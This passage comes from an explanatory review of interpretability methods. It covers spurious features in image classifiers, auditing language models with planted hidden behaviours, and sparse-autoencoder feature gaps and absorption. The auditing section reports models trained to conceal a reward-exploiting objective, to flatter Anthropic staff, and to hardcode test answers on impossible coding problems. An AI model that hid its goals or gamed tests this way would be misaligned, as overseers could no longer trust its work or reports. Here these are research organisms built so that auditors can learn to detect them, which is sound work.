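But the tasks differed. Wang and colleagues' annotators decided whether a marked region belonged to the object, so they knew what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo and colleagues' participants judged a whole model, and many had no warning. Seeing images from one class also helped the annotators. A feature that responds to water looks harmless in a random collection of lakes and boats, but is plainly a problem when the classifier uses it to recognize otters.

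Wang and colleagues then used both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images. They scored each image by standardizing its spurious features' activations within its class and averaging them. The lowest-scoring images included cases absent from the highest-scoring ones, such as otters on land. Across 89 models, accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the ten lowest-scoring images in a class than on the ten highest.

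In 15.7% of the classes, models were less accurate on the highest-scoring images than on the lowest-scoring ones. For car wheels, accuracy was 54.2% lower because many of the high-scoring images showed a whole car, which is the subject of other classes. A viewer who saw only the highest-scoring images could identify the correlated feature but wrongly guess whether it raises or lowers accuracy.

Nobody planted these 630 correlates, so nobody knows how many others the annotators missed. The lowest-scoring images at least showed that the correlates they identified mattered. Retraining only the final layer on the 100 lowest-scoring images from each affected class reduced the gap to below 5%, but lowered overall accuracy by one to three percentage points.

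### Hidden objectives in language models

More recent tests plant faults in the behavior of language models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Four human teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but the teams had a range of tools, so the result doesn't show which kind of evidence helped them find it. The same people also couldn't repeat the test once they knew the answer.

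Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could repeat the task as often as they liked. They built 56 models by planting 14 behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in four ways each. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With conversation alone, it found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings of texts for the investigated model to complete.

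SAEs made little difference overall. The tool recorded the most active features on 50 general prompts, so it selected extreme features from typical inputs. Several of the hidden behaviors appear only in specific contexts, and if none of the 50 prompts creates those contexts, the relevant features may stay inactive.

SAEs did help the agent detect one model's opposition to AI regulation, raising its successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. Features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each. The researchers chose this case from many as an illustration, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of the average benefit.

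Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE pointed to features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never worked out what the model was doing. Better sampling can't fix this failure, because the agent had already seen a revealing example and missed its significance.

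One model with a hidden behavior gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internal activity helped expose this. When an agent instead had the model generate user messages, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on these and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with two versions of the model. The generated messages worked because they were varied and came from what the model had learned, not because they maximized any feature's activation.

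These results depend on how researchers plant the behavior. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that how researchers train these models strongly affects how interpretable they are. One of its measures is the number of features relevant to the planted behavior among the 150 SAE features with the highest activations, or with the largest increases over the original model. Ranking by increase could help when a feature responds strongly to nearly everything, but it requires access to the model from before the fault was introduced.

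Current tests can therefore show which tools help an investigator find certain planted behaviors. None of these studies gave one group a feature's strongest examples and another group a sample of its whole range and compared how many wrong labels each group found.

### Features with gaps

Testing whether a feature is too narrow means looking for relevant texts that fail to activate it. Templeton and colleagues note that this is difficult because it requires an unbiased set of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they ran the opening of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages, and their feature for the bridge activated strongly on every version.

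*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests features on a large scale by having a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activate each feature. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

The number of features scoring 0.2 or less is firmer evidence than the number scoring 0.5 or less, because each score comes from only ten texts. A feature that responds to 80% of similar texts would still score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. If all 1,347 features were like that, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance, but almost none would score 0.2 or less.

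To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real activating examples, without knowing which texts had failed. They judged 79% of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Wider SAEs had more gaps, with average sensitivity between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The test left out rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the features in the widest SAEs.

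Sensitivity measures how reliably a feature responds to texts like its examples, not to texts that fit its label. If a feature labeled "dog" responds only to retrievers, all its examples will mention retrievers, and so will the new texts modeled on them. The feature could score 100% even though its label is wrong. To catch that mistake, a tester has to write texts from the label, including some about poodles.

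Some features miss examples of a concept in ways that are harder to describe than "every dog except poodles". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that seem to represent a word's first letter. One feature in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A second feature, which responds to "short", carried the information about its first letter instead. They call this effect "feature absorption".

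The SAE's training objective causes this. As with the merged dog-and-grass feature, a single feature that combines "short" and "starts with S" incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favors leaving the "starts with S" feature off for this word.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Then they made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The SAE's version of the common feature stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, which lowered its recall to 80%.

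They also tested whether the model used the absorbed information. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as close to "starts with S" as the main feature's, but the feature activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, while removing only the part of its direction that didn't represent the letter had no significant effect. The model still represented the first letter of "short", so the gap was in the SAE's description of the model.

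Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and more often in wider and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on 95% of words beginning with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a number feature that stops activating on dates and percentages once other features specialize in them. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses an absorption score to assess SAEs and explains it with a feature that covers seven of ten words beginning with S while other features cover the remaining three.

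The sampling formula also applies here, but the sample has to come from inputs that fit the label. If a feature misses 5% of words beginning with S, a random sample of 20 S words will include at least one it misses 64% of the time, and a sample of 59 will do so 95% of the time. A computer can list the words that begin with S, but for a label such as "deception", someone first has to decide which texts count, and the test will leave out any kind of deception they overlook.
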